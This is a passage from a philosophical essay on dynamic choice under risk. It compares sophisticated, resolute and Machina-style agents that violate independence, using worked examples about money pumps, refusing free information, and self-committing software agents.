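A sophisticated planner keeps separability but denies that a decision tree is equivalent to a list of the plans the tree allows. Rabinowicz observes that the two would be equivalent for an agent that chose a plan once and left a robot to carry it out. An agent that must make the later choices itself can choose from fewer plans, because it would not complete some of those on the list.

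Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, compares sophisticated planning to a game in which a different player moves at each choice point. The planner's solution corresponds to an equilibrium of that game, in which no player would gain by moving differently. The planner can also use backward induction to solve a tree one choice at a time, whereas finding the best complete plan may require comparing an enormous number of plans. Some learning algorithms also produce sophisticated policies.

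In the tree where a 1/3 chance of getting nothing comes before the choice between A and B, the planner gets a prospect worth 0.50, although the plan to take B is worth 0.56. It would therefore bind itself to B if doing so lowered the value of that plan by less than 0.06.

The price is easier to grasp as a lost chance of winning. The agent values a 10/33 chance of $3 million at exactly 0.50:

g(10/33) × 2.8 = 10/56 × 2.8 = 0.50.

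The plan to take B offers an 11/33 chance of winning $3 million. The planner would give up almost one eleventh of that chance to bind itself to the plan. If it could pay out of the prize instead, and its utility rises linearly between $1 million and $3 million, it would give up almost $333,000. An expected utility maximizer would give up nothing, since it keeps to its plan anyway.

Judged by the planner's own initial ranking, whoever sells the commitment helps the planner, which moves from 0.50 to something better. The planner loses only in comparison with declining the offer and then taking B, which it would not have done. Etchart-Vincent adds that competition among would-be exploiters should push their gains close to zero, so the planner would get nearly the whole 0.56. This would reduce the practical loss, but only if there are several sellers.

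### Paying not to know

Such an agent may also refuse free information. Suppose a die lies under a cup and the agent must choose one of two tickets:

- The *safe ticket* pays $1 million if the die shows 1 to 4.
- The *risky ticket* pays $3 million if the die shows 1 to 4 and a coin then lands heads.

Without looking at the die, the agent values the safe ticket at 0.50 and the risky one at 0.56, so it would take the risky one. If someone offers to lift the cup before the agent chooses, the agent can predict what it would do after looking. If the die shows 1 to 4, it will prefer the safe ticket, which it will then value at 1, to the risky one, which it will value at 0.93. Otherwise neither ticket pays. Looking would therefore give it a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which it currently values at 0.50. A sophisticated planner declines to look, and would give up to 0.06 in value to avoid looking.

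In this case the information is no use to an expected utility maximizer either, since with utilities of 1 and 2.8 it takes the risky ticket regardless. But the planner may also refuse useful information. Suppose there is also a *consolation ticket*, which pays a small prize with a utility of 0.1 if the die shows 5 or 6. An agent that looks can then win something in every case. Under Lara Buchak's rule, applied to the same numbers, the value of a gamble with two prizes is the smaller prize's utility times g of the chance of winning at least that much, plus the larger prize's extra utility times g of the chance of winning it.

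If the planner looks, it will take the safe ticket on 1 to 4 and the consolation ticket otherwise:

g(1) × 0.1 + g(2/3) × 0.9 = 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55.

That is still less than the 0.56 it gets by not looking. An expected utility maximizer would look, and raise its expected utility from 0.93 to 0.97. A resolute chooser would also look, planning to take the risky ticket on 1 to 4 and the consolation ticket on 5 or 6, a prospect worth 0.59. The sophisticated planner can't get 0.59 because it would take the safe ticket after seeing a 1 to 4.

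Rabinowicz thinks that a defender of sophisticated choice has to accept such results and dismiss as prejudice the belief that information and freedom of choice can never harm a sensible agent. This position is consistent, and people who hide biscuits from themselves accept that freedom of choice can harm them. The position is harder to accept here, though, because the agent's tastes don't change and it knows that the information is accurate.

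Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, has a different answer for agents that avoid gambles with unknown odds. His example is an investor in a drug company who knows that the drug has a 1/3 chance of regular performance, but not how the other 2/3 divides between good and bad. The usual argument against such investors assumes that they expect to learn only whether performance is bad. Hill replies that they may expect a fuller report, or none, and that consistency should apply to the possibilities they actually plan for. He shows that they then turn down information only when accepting it would compromise other information they expected to receive, so the information isn't free.

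Hill's answer is a good reason not to assume that an observer's decision tree is also the agent's. But it doesn't defend the planner with the die, because that agent knows all the odds and exactly what it would see under the cup, and has no other source of information to protect.

### Seidenfeld's charge of incoherence

Seidenfeld objects that the planner violates a principle he calls *dynamic substitution*: swapping one option for an equally good one at a later choice point should not affect whether a plan is acceptable. At the choice between A and B, the planner values B at 0.93, so it would like some certain sum C, a little under $1 million, exactly as much. From the start, however, a commitment to B is worth 0.56, while a commitment to C is worth only ½ × 0.93, or 0.47. The planner would therefore pay to commit to B but refuse to commit to C even for free, although it will be indifferent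 between them when it reaches the choice.

Edward McClennen objected that the principle begs the question. Anyone who rejects independence already denies that equally good prizes can be swapped inside a lottery, and has no obvious reason to accept swaps at choice points. Seidenfeld answered that a sophisticated planner can't avoid the principle, because it follows from having a single ranking of plans and using backward induction to determine which plans are feasible. He argued that if B and C are equally good at the later choice, backward induction permits both, so a plan to take B and a plan to take C must be equally acceptable at the start.

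Rabinowicz found that this step depends on what the agent expects to do when it is indifferent:

- If it expects to keep to its plan unless it has a reason to depart from it, both plans are feasible. But one is worth 0.56 and the other 0.47, so only the plan to take B is acceptable.
- If it expects to pick at random, it can't count on completing either plan, so neither is feasible.
- If a plan counts as feasible whenever the agent *might* complete it, both plans have the same value, since starting either leads to the same random pick. But that value depends on the menu. Remove B, and a plan to take C becomes worse. The planner then has no reason to accept a single ranking that holds for every menu.

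None of these readings gives Seidenfeld his proof, and he has not shown any contradiction beyond the violation of independence itself.

### Whether a sure loss proves anything

The sure loss of the fee remains a problem. Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz say that the existence of a better plan doesn't count against an agent that would not have carried it out. Gustafsson replies that he is criticizing the agent's preferences, not its first choice. Paying may be rational given those preferences, but they prevent the agent from carrying out the better plan.

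Johanna Thoma's defense of sophisticated planners doesn't depend on which plans are available. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), she asks which of an agent's attitudes define its ends, because an agent does badly by its own standards only if it fails to serve its ends. Her example is Frieda, who has the Allais preferences and pays a small sum to bind herself to the gamble for $5 million. Thoma considers two possibilities for which of Frieda's attitudes define her ends.

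One possibility is that Frieda's attitudes to risk are among her ends, so that she values having a safe prospect and not only the money it may bring. If what counts is her attitude to the prospects open to her when she chooses, she should pay beforehand to bind herself, and she should take the sure million if she reaches it. Each choice serves the ends she has at the time, and the later one isn't mistaken just because her earlier ends would have favored something else. Hammond's argument also requires her to satisfy her ranking of the prospects that were open at the start, and Thoma finds no single account of her ends that supports both requirements.

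If attitudes to risk can be ends, we can't assume that a sure loss is bad by any standard, even for Frieda, who prefers more money to less and ends up with less in every case. Thoma imagines someone who wants certainty so badly that they choose a safe option that pays less than the alternative whatever happens. If the desire for certainty is beyond criticism, so is that choice. Thoma therefore thinks that anyone who wants general principles of choice under uncertainty should not count attitudes to risk as ends.

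The other possibility is that only outcomes matter to Frieda, and her attitude to risk is just her way of pursuing them. Thoma then accepts that the sure loss is a failing, but denies that Frieda must adopt expected utility to avoid it. Suppose the Cookie Monster cares only about how many cookies it gets. It may reasonably keep 40 cookies or give them up for a coin toss that pays 100, since its love of cookies doesn't settle which is better. If either choice is permissible, Frieda does nothing wrong by taking the gamble even though she would rather have the sure million. She could therefore take it without paying the fee to bind herself.

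This defends preferences that violate independence better than it defends sophisticated planners. The agent in the tree cares only about sums of money, so the second possibility describes it more naturally. On that reading, the planner's loss is a reason to stop being a sophisticated planner. Gustafsson and Thoma agree that something about the agent prevents it from following the better plan, but he blames its preferences while she blames its insistence on acting on them at every step.

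### A planner that can rewrite itself

So far the planner has had to buy its commitments from somebody else, but a software agent that can modify itself might make them for free. Strotz's preference for precommitment then becomes an argument against remaining a sophisticated planner. At the start of the tree, the agent should turn itself into one that will take B at the later choice, provided the change is reliable and the agent loses less than 0.06 in value by making it. A naive chooser or an expected utility maximizer would see no reason to change, but the sophisticated planner does because it correctly predicts its own behavior.

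The change has to be hard to undo, because after the chance event the agent would want to return to its old way of choosing. Once changed, the agent is a resolute chooser, at least for the plan it had when it changed. In this tree it behaves like an expected utility maximizer that values $3 million at more than twice $1 million. It doesn't become one, though, because if it had started at the choice between A and B, it would have had no reason to change and would have taken A.

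The difference remains even if the agent prepares for both situations at once. Suppose it must settle how it will choose before it knows whether it will face A and B immediately or only after surviving the 1/3 risk. With the same rule for gambles with two prizes, its plans have these values:

| Plan | Each situation equally likely | Immediate choice 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Take A in both | 0.71 | 0.94 |
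| Take B in both | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| A if immediate, B after the risk | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| B if immediate, A after the risk | 0.67 | 0.87 |

At even odds, the agent would rewrite itself to take B in both situations, and at 90% it would rewrite itself to take A in both. The rewritten agent still evaluates its whole prospect with the function g, so its choice between A and B depends on how likely it was to face each situation, which can't happen with an expected utility maximizer.

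What the agent becomes also depends on when it can first modify itself. If that happens after the chance event, it no longer has to consider the 1/3 risk and will take A without wanting to change anything. By Strotz's point about uncertainty, an agent that doesn't know which choices it will face also has a reason to keep some options open, so it may prefer a rule for making and keeping plans to a commitment to any one act.

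## McClennen's case for resolute choosers

A sophisticated planner that could easily rewrite itself would become a resolute chooser. The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks an agent can be resolute without rewriting itself. His defense of resolute choosers in his 1990 book, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, is narrow. In the chapter *Connections*, he describes resolute choice as the solution to "a very specific problem", which is how an agent whose preferences don't fit expected utility can stay dynamically consistent.

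### Four conditions on plans

McClennen begins by taking Hammond's argument apart. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions*, he finds two ideas inside Hammond's consequentialism. One concerns problems that a single choice settles, and the other says that the structure of a tree shouldn't affect which consequences an agent accepts. He adds two conditions on later choices, which makes four in all. Lotito sets them out formally:

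- *Simple reduction*: if one choice at the outset settles everything, the agent accepts a plan exactly when it accepts the prospect that the plan leads to.
- *Equivalence of tree and plan list*: the agent accepts a plan in a tree exactly when it would accept the same plan from a list, with some mechanism to carry it out.
- *Dynamic consistency*: at a later point that an accepted plan can reach, the agent accepts exactly the moves that continue a plan it accepted at the start.
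- *Separability*: at that point, the agent accepts exactly the moves it would accept if the tree began there.

Dynamic consistency and separability are easy to confuse because both constrain later choices, but an agent can satisfy either without the other. For a point n in a decision tree, let P(n) be the continuations of the plans the agent accepted at the start, L(n) the continuations it accepts when it reaches n, and F(n) the continuations it would accept if it faced the same options as a new problem. Dynamic consistency requires P(n) = L(n), and separability requires L(n) = F(n).

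The agent that values gambles at g(p) × u(prize) can't satisfy all four conditions. Suppose it faces a tree in which a 1/3 chance of nothing comes before the choice between A, the sure $1 million, and B, the 1/2 chance of $3 million. If it picks from a list of plans for this tree, simple reduction requires it to pick the plan to take B, which is worth 0.56 against 0.50 for the plan to take A. The equivalence of tree and list requires it to accept the same plan in the tree. Dynamic consistency then requires it to take B when it reaches the choice, and separability requires it to take B if the choice stands alone. But simple reduction requires it to take A when the choice stands alone, because A is then worth 1.00 and B 0.93.

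The naive chooser avoids the contradiction by giving up dynamic consistency, the sophisticated planner by giving up the equivalence of tree and list, and the resolute chooser by giving up separability. Hammond's premises don't distinguish the naive chooser from the sophisticated planner, since both violate consequentialism. McClennen's conditions show that the planner still ranks plans by their prospects, but only the plans it would carry out.

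### An outcome that every self prefers

McClennen decides which condition to drop by using a test he traces to Hume. As Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, a condition counts as a requirement of rational choice only if agents that violate it pursue their own objectives less effectively than they could have in the same circumstances. McClennen argues that separability fails this test, which is much the same one that defenders of expected utility rely on when they appeal to money pumps.

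The naive chooser does badly by this standard. In an example of McClennen's that Lotito retells, an agent prefers $2,400 for sure to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The agent first chooses between a branch and a side bet. The branch has a 34% chance of leading to a choice between the sure $2,400 and the gamble, and otherwise pays nothing. The side bet pays $2,401 on the same 34% chance and $1 otherwise. The agent ranks the side bet above a plan to take the $2,400 and below a plan to gamble. The naive chooser enters the branch planning to gamble, then takes the $2,400 if it gets the chance, so it always ends up with a dollar less than the side bet would have paid. The sophisticated planner foresees this and takes the side bet, while the resolute chooser enters the branch and gambles if it gets the chance.

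So foresight is enough to avoid a sure loss in that tree. In the chapter *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective*, McClennen concludes more generally that violating independence need not lead an agent to a dominated plan, one that does worse than another available plan whatever happens. His objection to the sophisticated planner, restated in *The feasibility of resolute choice*, depends on there being someone who sells commitments. The planner pays a modest fee for a commitment it could have made itself, and doing so would have left it better off "regardless of the turn of events".

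The seller who offers to bind the agent to B before the chance event is a case of this. Suppose the fee costs 0.01 in utility in every outcome. The agent can then end up in three ways, which it ranks differently at the start and at the later choice:

| What the agent does | Value at the start | Value at the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the offer and takes B (resolute) | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Pays the fee and is committed to B (sophisticated) | 0.55 | 0.92 |
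| Declines the offer and takes A (naive) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

McClennen treats the agent at each choice point as a separate "self" with its own ranking. Both selves prefer the resolute outcome to the sophisticated one, and the resolute chooser is richer by the fee even if the chance event goes badly. McClennen says the sophisticated outcome is not *intrapersonally optimal*, because another way of choosing would have suited all the agent's selves better.

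The die under the cup is a second example. If the die shows 1 to 4, the planner that refused to look and the resolute chooser that looked both hold the risky ticket. If it shows 5 or 6, the resolute chooser wins the consolation prize and the planner wins nothing, so no self of the resolute chooser would trade places with the planner.

Verbeek notes in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007) that McClennen claims superiority for resolute choice only where the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best. They can't agree if nobody is selling commitments. The planner then takes A without paying anything, and the self at the start prefers B while the self at the choice prefers A. The resolute chooser does better in this tree only by its ranking at the start, and anyone who thinks that ranking should take priority needs a further argument.

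### Whether a resolution will hold

In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, McClennen states the planner's reply, which is that people can make resolutions but perhaps can't carry them out. If they can't, anyone who tries to be resolute will behave like a naive chooser, and the outcome worth 0.56 was never available.

McClennen replies that an agent could plausibly carry out its resolution where all its selves would lose by failing to. According to Lotito, sophisticated planning treats an agent's selves as different people in a non-cooperative game, whereas resolute choice treats them as parties to a bargain. McClennen's reply is only a partial answer. The later self gains from the bargain compared with paying the fee, but once the agent has declined the offer, the later self can have A, which it values at 1.00. To honor the bargain, it has to turn down an extra 0.07 after it has already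 received the bargain's benefit. The selves' shared interests also don't always pick out one plan. When Lotito extends the model to games between two players, some games have two outcomes that both players prefer to the outcome of sophisticated planning, and something like bargaining has to settle which they aim for.

The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray (1999) is more hopeful about cooperation between selves. In *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, he points out that selves are parts of the same mind, so they can't bluff or hide their intentions from each other as players in a game can. He also treats resolve as a matter of degree. Each self is willing to give up only a limited amount of value for the shared goal of avoiding dominated plans.

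His procedure starts with a set of plans that no other plan dominates and works backward from the last choices. At each choice point, the agent vetoes any plan that is worse for it than the best surviving plan available there by more than its tolerance. At the start, it picks the best remaining plan. In the running example, the later self vetoes B if its tolerance is below 0.07. With a higher tolerance, B survives and the agent behaves as a resolute chooser.

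The seller's offer exposes a weakness in the procedure. Paying the fee is a dominated plan, so the procedure removes it at the outset. If the later self then vetoes B, the agent can only take A, which is worth 0.50 at the start. The ordinary sophisticated planner pays the fee and gets 0.55. An agent that lacks the resolve to complete the better plan therefore does worse, by its initial ranking, if it excludes dominated plans.

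Resolute choice also takes more computation, because without separability an agent can't solve a decision tree one choice at a time. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, proposes tractable procedures that still keep an agent from being money-pumped or paying to avoid information. One of these, the veto procedure, passes a list of surviving plans back through the tree instead of a single best continuation.

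### Four ways of being resolute

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice looks plausible only until somebody explains how it is supposed to work. He finds six versions in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments. Four are relevant here. In the other two, the agent either has preferences about keeping to its plan or follows the plan only where it has no preference against doing so. He mostly tests the versions on agents with circular preferences, but his objections also apply to an agent that planned to take B and prefers A when it has to choose.

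In the simplest version, the agent reaches the choice, prefers A, and takes B because that was the plan. Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences are supposed to reflect everything it cares about, so if it prefers A all things considered, nothing is left that could make B the rational choice. One reply, from the philosopher David Gauthier, is that the agent should compare following the plan with the prospect it would have had if it had never adopted one. B is now worth 0.93. Without the plan, the agent's prospect at the start was worth 0.50, or 0.55 if it paid the seller, so by this comparison the agent is still better off with the plan. Gustafsson answers that those prospects are no longer available, and that the agent would give up A, worth 1.00, by taking B.

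An agent might instead revise its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it prefers B by the time it reaches the choice and has no temptation to resist. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the point, because if an agent has to replace its preferences to escape exploitation, something was wrong with the old ones. He adds that revising is a further option that belongs in the decision tree, and that it may leave the agent worse off. If the seller charges 0.01 and the agent would lose more than that by revising, it should pay the seller instead, so the money pump still exploits it.

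The objection about price is sound, but the claim that revision concedes the point is weaker than it seems. The agent revises only one preference, and only during one plan. Like the planner that rewrites itself, it would still take A if it had no plan, so its behavior across different decision trees violates independence as much as before. An agent that permanently lost its old preferences would better fit what Gustafsson has in mind.

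In the next version, adopting a plan removes the agent's ability to do anything else. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because someone who has decided to stay at home can still go out, even if they won't. If an agent does have some way to make itself unable to deviate from its plan, that is again an extra option, as when Odysseus can sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or free. A decision tree without that option remains possible, and the agent is still exploitable in it.

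The first of these points depends on the kind of agent. Software that stores a sequence of moves and executes it without looking at the alternatives can't deviate. If it always works this way, it doesn't need a separate act of disabling itself, which a decision tree might omit or make too expensive. Gustafsson could still criticize the software's preferences on the grounds that they would get some other agent exploited, but that wouldn't help anyone exploit the software.

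Finally, the agent might keep its preference for A over B but also have a second-order preference for being steadfast, which overrides the first. Gustafsson repeats Steele's objection that a wish to honor commitments belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, which would make a second level unnecessary.

A defender can reply that steadfastness may regulate how an agent chooses without being something it wants. Suppose the agent could pay for a chance to make and keep a plan in a tree where doing so had no effect on the money. An agent that valued steadfastness would pay a little. The agent in the running example cares only about money, so it would pay nothing, but it may still reliably keep its plans. Including "kept its plan" in the outcomes would therefore misdescribe what it wants. However, this reply brings the second-order version close to the first, because the agent again does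 something other than what its preferences over outcomes favor.

### When the reason for a plan has lapsed

Gustafsson's answer to Gauthier is the most serious of these objections. The agent adopted the plan to take B because it offered the best prospect at the start. By the time the agent reaches the choice, the 1/3 risk of getting nothing has passed and the seller has gone, so what made the plan attractive no longer gives the agent a reason to take B. The agent decided earlier to take B, but in Gustafsson's view a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything.

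The toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka devised and Verbeek retells, illustrates the difficulty. An eccentric millionaire will pay you a million dollars if you form a plan today to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you sick for a day or two. You get the money for forming the plan, whether or not you drink. A sophisticated planner sees that it will have no reason to drink tomorrow, so it can't form the plan. A naive chooser may form the plan, but the millionaire knows it would not follow through and doesn't pay. Only the resolute chooser gets the million, and it then makes itself sick for no further gain. The seller's offer has the same structure on a smaller scale. The agent avoided the fee because it was an agent that would take B, even though taking B gains it nothing by its ranking at the time.

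The philosopher Michael Bratman (2005) describes two strategies for explaining how an intention could keep its authority in cases of temptation. One holds that rationality may sometimes depend mainly on a policy of action, such as sticking to one's intentions, and less on how the agent ranks its options at the moment. The other starts from the idea that we judge an agent's rationality relative to a point of view that is truly its own.

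The appeal to the agent's own point of view is most promising where the later preference is in some way alien to the agent. Ulysses can disown what he wants under the sirens' influence, but an agent whose tastes stay fixed has no more reason to disown its later ranking of A and B than its earlier one. The remaining defense appeals to a policy of sticking to intentions, and its defender has to explain why an agent should have that policy. The natural answer is that agents with the policy do better.

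### Whether success can justify a way of choosing

Verbeek calls this kind of answer "pragmatic foundationalism", a term he takes from McClennen, and attributes it to both McClennen and Gauthier. It holds that bringing success by the agent's own standards is both necessary and sufficient for a choice procedure to be rational. Verbeek rejects both claims.

Verbeek starts from an objection by the philosopher David Velleman. If we choose a procedure because it brings good results, we are already using a procedure for choosing, and we have yet to establish that this one is correct. Velleman concludes that finding the right procedure is a question about what to believe, to which good results are irrelevant. Verbeek hesitates to call the pragmatic argument circular, because a pragmatist denies that accepting a procedure means believing something true. But he agrees with Velleman about the relation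 between rationality and success. A rational belief can turn out false, and even a worthless method can produce a true one. If actions are like beliefs in this respect, whether a way of choosing succeeds doesn't settle whether it is rational.

Gauthier rejects this analogy. He argues that someone in Stalin's Russia might have recognized that it was safer to believe everything the party said, while also seeing that the evidence was against the party's claims. But nobody can recognize, when they act, that they would succeed better by ignoring the methods aimed at success. Verbeek replies that success in action corresponds to truth in belief, not safety, and that nobody could recognize a belief as true while their best methods led them to reject it. Any sensible method would take account of what they had recognized. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a procedure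 to be rational, although an agent needs good grounds to expect success.

He describes three agents to show that success doesn't single out resolute choice. Each agent's favorite plan involves a later choice that the agent will dislike when the time comes to make it. Each agent also has a middling option that it could take right away.

The first agent wants to minimize its greatest possible regret. Lottery X pays $5, $2 or $10, depending on which of three events occurs. In the same events, Y pays $10, $5 or $1, and Z pays $0, $10 or $4. The agent's regret is the gap between what it gets and the most it could have had in that event. When all three lotteries are available, the greatest regret is $8 for X, $9 for Y and $10 for Z, so the agent plans to end up with X, but it must first pass up Y. Once Y is gone, the greatest regret is still $8 for X but only $6 for Z, so Z looks better. Verbeek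 thinks this agent should be resolute and take X, because regret concerns everything it could have had, including Y.

The second is the potential addict in Hammond's example. Verbeek recommends sophisticated choice here, since willpower is likely to fail and most addicts wish they weren't addicted. The third is Mark, a boy in Gauthier's example who finds girls "yucky" but has noticed that slightly older boys change their minds. Mark could resolve to keep away from girls, or enroll in an all-male military school to protect himself from his future preferences. Verbeek thinks he should do neither and let his preferences change, as a naive chooser would.

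These cases show that a pattern of preferences doesn't determine how an agent should plan. They are less damaging to McClennen's argument about risk, which Verbeek sets aside to discuss choices under certainty. The addict and Mark each want different things at different times, and we favor one of their standpoints over the other for reasons unrelated to planning. The agent choosing between A and B doesn't change in that way. The regret minimizer most resembles this agent, and Verbeek thinks it should keep to its plan. But its reason comes from a standard of value that already takes account of lost options, a standard that the agent with the function g doesn't have.

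### Irrational and infeasible

Suppose Gustafsson and Verbeek are both right. An agent that takes B while preferring A is irrational, the reason for its plan has lapsed, and the money it saves on fees doesn't justify its way of choosing. Such an agent would be no less likely to exist. Gustafsson makes the same distinction. He is defending money-pump arguments, which are about what is rational, not money pumps as schemes for making money. Experiments have found that people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly, and he doesn't think this is a problem for his arguments. He thinks someone who changes their preferences to stop losing money has learned the lesson.

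Objections about feasibility do matter for predicting what agents will do. If agents abandon their resolutions at the moment of choice, or if the effort of revising a preference outweighs the benefit, we should expect few resolute choosers. The addict shows that these are serious worries for people. But they depend on facts about human willpower and the effort of changing one's mind, which may not hold for a trained policy.

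Such a policy assigns a probability to taking B at the choice that follows the chance event, and also to taking B when A and B are the only options from the beginning. If the agent's observations distinguish the two situations, training can raise the first probability and lower the second. The agent then behaves like a resolute chooser, without having to persuade a later self or store a resolution that it might abandon.

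It is unclear whether this agent even acts against a preference. Jaffray notes that if an agent's choices at different points of a tree depend on each other, we have to infer its preferences from what it would choose if it faced the same options in isolation, not from what it does in the tree. On that definition, "it prefers A but takes B" means only that the agent would take A in isolation but takes B in the tree. Gustafsson requires more of a preference, namely a disposition to form a mental ranking of the options. A trained policy might have no such ranking for its choice to contradict.

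## Machina's case for preferences that remember past risks

A resolute chooser takes B even though it would prefer A if it considered the two afresh. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes an agent that doesn't have this problem, because it prefers B when it reaches the choice.

### Consumed or irrelevant

According to the standard argument, an agent that violates independence plans to take B and then switches to A. As Lotito explains, Machina thinks this argument tacitly assumes that the 1/3 risk of getting nothing stops mattering once it has passed. Machina replies that a risk the agent has run is gone in the sense of "consumed", not "irrelevant". An agent that violates independence already lets what happens on one branch affect how it ranks options on another. Insisting that this influence ends when a branch drops out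 assumes separability, which is the point in dispute.

Machina's alternative is a rule for ranking options partway through a tree. Suppose the agent had a probability p of reaching its present position and would otherwise have received C. Let V be its ranking of lotteries at the start. It then values an option X at

V(pX + (1 − p)C).

So the agent adds to each option the branch that didn't happen, and ranks the resulting lotteries as it would have at the start. In the running example, p is 2/3 and C is nothing, so A is worth 0.50 on arrival and B 0.56. The agent takes B because it prefers B. It doesn't need a plan, and its earlier and later rankings agree.

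The agent's earlier and later rankings agree in every other tree too, because the later ranking is the earlier one applied to the options that remain. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) formalizes this rule for games and shows that a player who follows it never wants to abandon an optimal strategy midway. An agent that follows the rule can therefore be dynamically consistent however it ranks lotteries.

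An updating expected utility maximizer also satisfies Machina's rule, but it can forget its history without changing any choice, because the branch that didn't happen adds the same amount to the value of every option.

Other agents can't forget past risks as safely. In an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, which Lotito retells, someone draws a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a prize Q. A white ball leads to a choice between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa thought this choice should not depend on Q. But if Machina's agent has the Allais preferences, its choice does depend on Q. It takes the sure million if Q was $1 million and the gamble if Q was nothing.

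The agent in the running example behaves similarly. Suppose it gets $1 million instead of nothing when the chance event goes badly. By Buchak's rule for gambles with several prizes, the plan to take A is now worth 1.00 and the plan to take B is worth 0.86, so the agent takes A on arrival. It switches to A whenever the prize it would have won on the other branch has a utility between 0.3 and 1.

### The mother and the treat

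Machina's best-known example, adapted from one by the economist Peter Diamond, makes this kind of dependence look reasonable. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The coin lands heads, so Abigail is to get the treat.

If the mother treats this as a new problem, she should toss again, since she prefers a toss to giving the treat to Abigail outright. After the second toss she would want a third, and nobody would ever get the treat. Under Machina's rule, she stops after one toss and gives Abigail the treat, because this completes a lottery in which each child had an even chance, and she likes that lottery best. Tossing again would complete a lottery in which Benjamin had a 3/4 chance, and giving the treat to Benjamin would complete one in which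 he was certain to get it.

Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but denies that she cares about a part of the tree that is no longer possible. In his view, she cares about fairness, which belongs in the description of the outcome. "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are then different outcomes, and after the toss the mother only has to look ahead to see which she can bring about. He notes that the philosopher James Joyce gave much the same answer.

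Like the appeal to regret in the Allais case, this reply needs a limit, or it could explain away any violation. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The philosopher John Broome's similar test distinguishes outcomes when an agent may rationally prefer one to the other. Both tests let the mother distinguish a fair result from an unfair one, but they let the agent in the running example distinguish "nothing" from "nothing after surviving an earlier risk" only if it is reasonable to care about the difference.

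The limit keeps expected utility from being empty, but the theory now depends on a judgment about what an agent may reasonably care about, because that judgment determines whether someone violates the axioms. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal approach. The judgment is little help in predicting what a trained agent will do, since training can produce agents that care about unreasonable things. If an agent takes B after a 1/3 risk and A without one, redescribing the outcomes doesn't change that behavior.

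### Caring about a risk that has passed

It can also seem irrational to care about a past risk at all. Gustafsson argues that opportunities an agent has already lost are sunk costs and should not affect what it does next. One possible answer is that a past risk has been "consumed", like a meal, and someone who had soup at lunch may sensibly want something else for dinner. But lunch leaves something behind, such as the memory of the taste, and it is less clear what remains of a risk that came to nothing.

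Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* offers a plausible answer in the mother's case. They argue that having a chance at the treat benefits a child, even if the child loses the toss. If the mother ignored the result, she would take that benefit away. So she has a reason, independent of any plan she made, to stick to the result.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this defense extends to the Allais preferences. Someone with those preferences may want to eliminate risk, or to avoid regretting that they turned down a sure million. Taking the million achieves either aim, whatever chance events came before. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that this person should take the sure million in both versions of the Allais problem when the choice comes after the chance event, and should expect to do so. They would give up the assumption that someone must rank plans in a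 decision tree the same way they would rank the same lotteries in a single choice.

This is a strong objection to Machina's rule as an account of what the agent has reason to do. The agent in the running example cares only about money, and it lost none to the risk it survived. A defender can reply that the agent never valued each branch separately, so nothing in its preferences implies that a branch should stop mattering once it is ruled out. That reply shows the agent is consistent but doesn't give it a reason to care about the risk.

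### How far back the history goes

To apply the rule, one has to know where the tree begins. The agent may have run other risks before the 1/3 risk in the example. If each was a risk of ending up with nothing, only the overall probability p of reaching the choice matters. On arrival, A is worth g(p) and B is worth 2.8 × g(p/2):

| Probability of reaching the choice | Value of A | Value of B | B as a multiple of A |
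|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 9/10 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| 1/100 | 0.0050 | 0.0070 | 1.40 |

The agent prefers A only if p is above 8/9. So a single earlier risk of more than 1/9 makes it take B, however long ago that risk was.

An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities values B at 1.4 times A in every row, and the ratio for Machina's agent approaches 1.4 as p falls. When p is small, g(p) is close to p/2, so halving the chance of winning roughly halves its weight. An agent that takes a long enough record of such risks into account is therefore hard to distinguish from an expected utility maximizer. This result depends on the shape of g near zero and on the earlier risks having been risks of getting nothing.

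The rule doesn't determine whether the agent takes A or B until someone specifies which history counts. The beginning of a training episode is a natural place to start counting a trained agent's history, and some algorithms for training risk-averse agents keep a summary of the episode so far.

The dependence on history causes further trouble when other agents are involved, because p may then depend on what someone else was likely to do. Dekel and colleagues construct a two-player game in which the second player moves after learning what the first has done. Backward induction normally finds a single solution to such a game if there are no ties, but this game has three equilibria when the second player follows Machina's rule. The second player's preference depends on how likely the first was to give it the move, and the first player's choice depends on that preference. Dekel and colleagues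 write that the rule doesn't permit "snipping the decision tree" and solving the pieces separately.

### A weaker condition on later choices

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, accept Machina's criticism of Hammond's premises but think that Machina's agent needs some restriction. If past risks matter because they bring disappointment or elation, they should stop mattering when there is nothing to be disappointed or elated about. Suppose a lottery is among the best available at the start, the agent can still have exactly that lottery later, and every other option at that later point was also available at the start. Gul and Lantto's *weak consequentialism* requires the lottery to still be acceptable then.

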